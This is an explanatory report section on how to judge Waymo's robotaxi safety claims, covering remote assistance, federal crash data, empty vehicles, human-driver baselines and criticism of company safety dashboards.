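When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can request more information from a person elsewhere. Waymo calls this remote assistance and considers the car autonomous rather than teleoperated, because its software still does the driving. An outside audit found that the remote assistance programme follows industry best practices.

Federal crash data don't separate remote driving from remote assistance. Cruise listed a remote operator or assistant for its driverless crashes, while Waymo listed no operator, although it uses remote assistance. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of federal crash reports, that counting only "no operator" crashes as driverless leaves 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Including crashes listed with a remote operator or assistant brings in Cruise, but perhaps also some crashes in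 which a person was driving remotely.

The crash rate of the whole service, including any human help, is the useful figure for passengers, but it may overstate what AI can do alone. An assessor would also need to know how often the cars send requests for help, and what they would do if nobody answered. Waymo's explanation of its safety figures doesn't include the rate of requests. METR's estimate for Tesla was stricter because it counted every takeover as a failure.

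### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. It replies that the crashes come from mandatory federal reports, that anyone can download the data, and that its methods have passed peer review. The IIHS study makes this reply much stronger, but Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions may affect judgements about blame. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model gave the same result from the companies' text in only seven of them.

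Many robotaxis are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Across all companies, Jang found that people were hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to Waymo's advantage in crashes per mile. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%, which answers most of the objection about empty cars.

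Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics say Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

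Nobody can reliably exclude distracted or drunk drivers from the human crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both the average driver and the sober, attentive driver legitimate baselines. The average driver is the right baseline for estimating how road safety changes when a robotaxi replaces a typical car. Waymo would need the sober, attentive baseline to claim that its software drives better than a competent person paying attention, and its advantage would almost certainly be smaller.

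Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual failures, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams, according to Infobae. The freeway ban supports his point about unusual failures. But raw crash counts can make safety look worse than it is. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A fairer dashboard would keep the crash rates and add the number of times cars entered closed roads, blocked emergency vehicles or needed human help.
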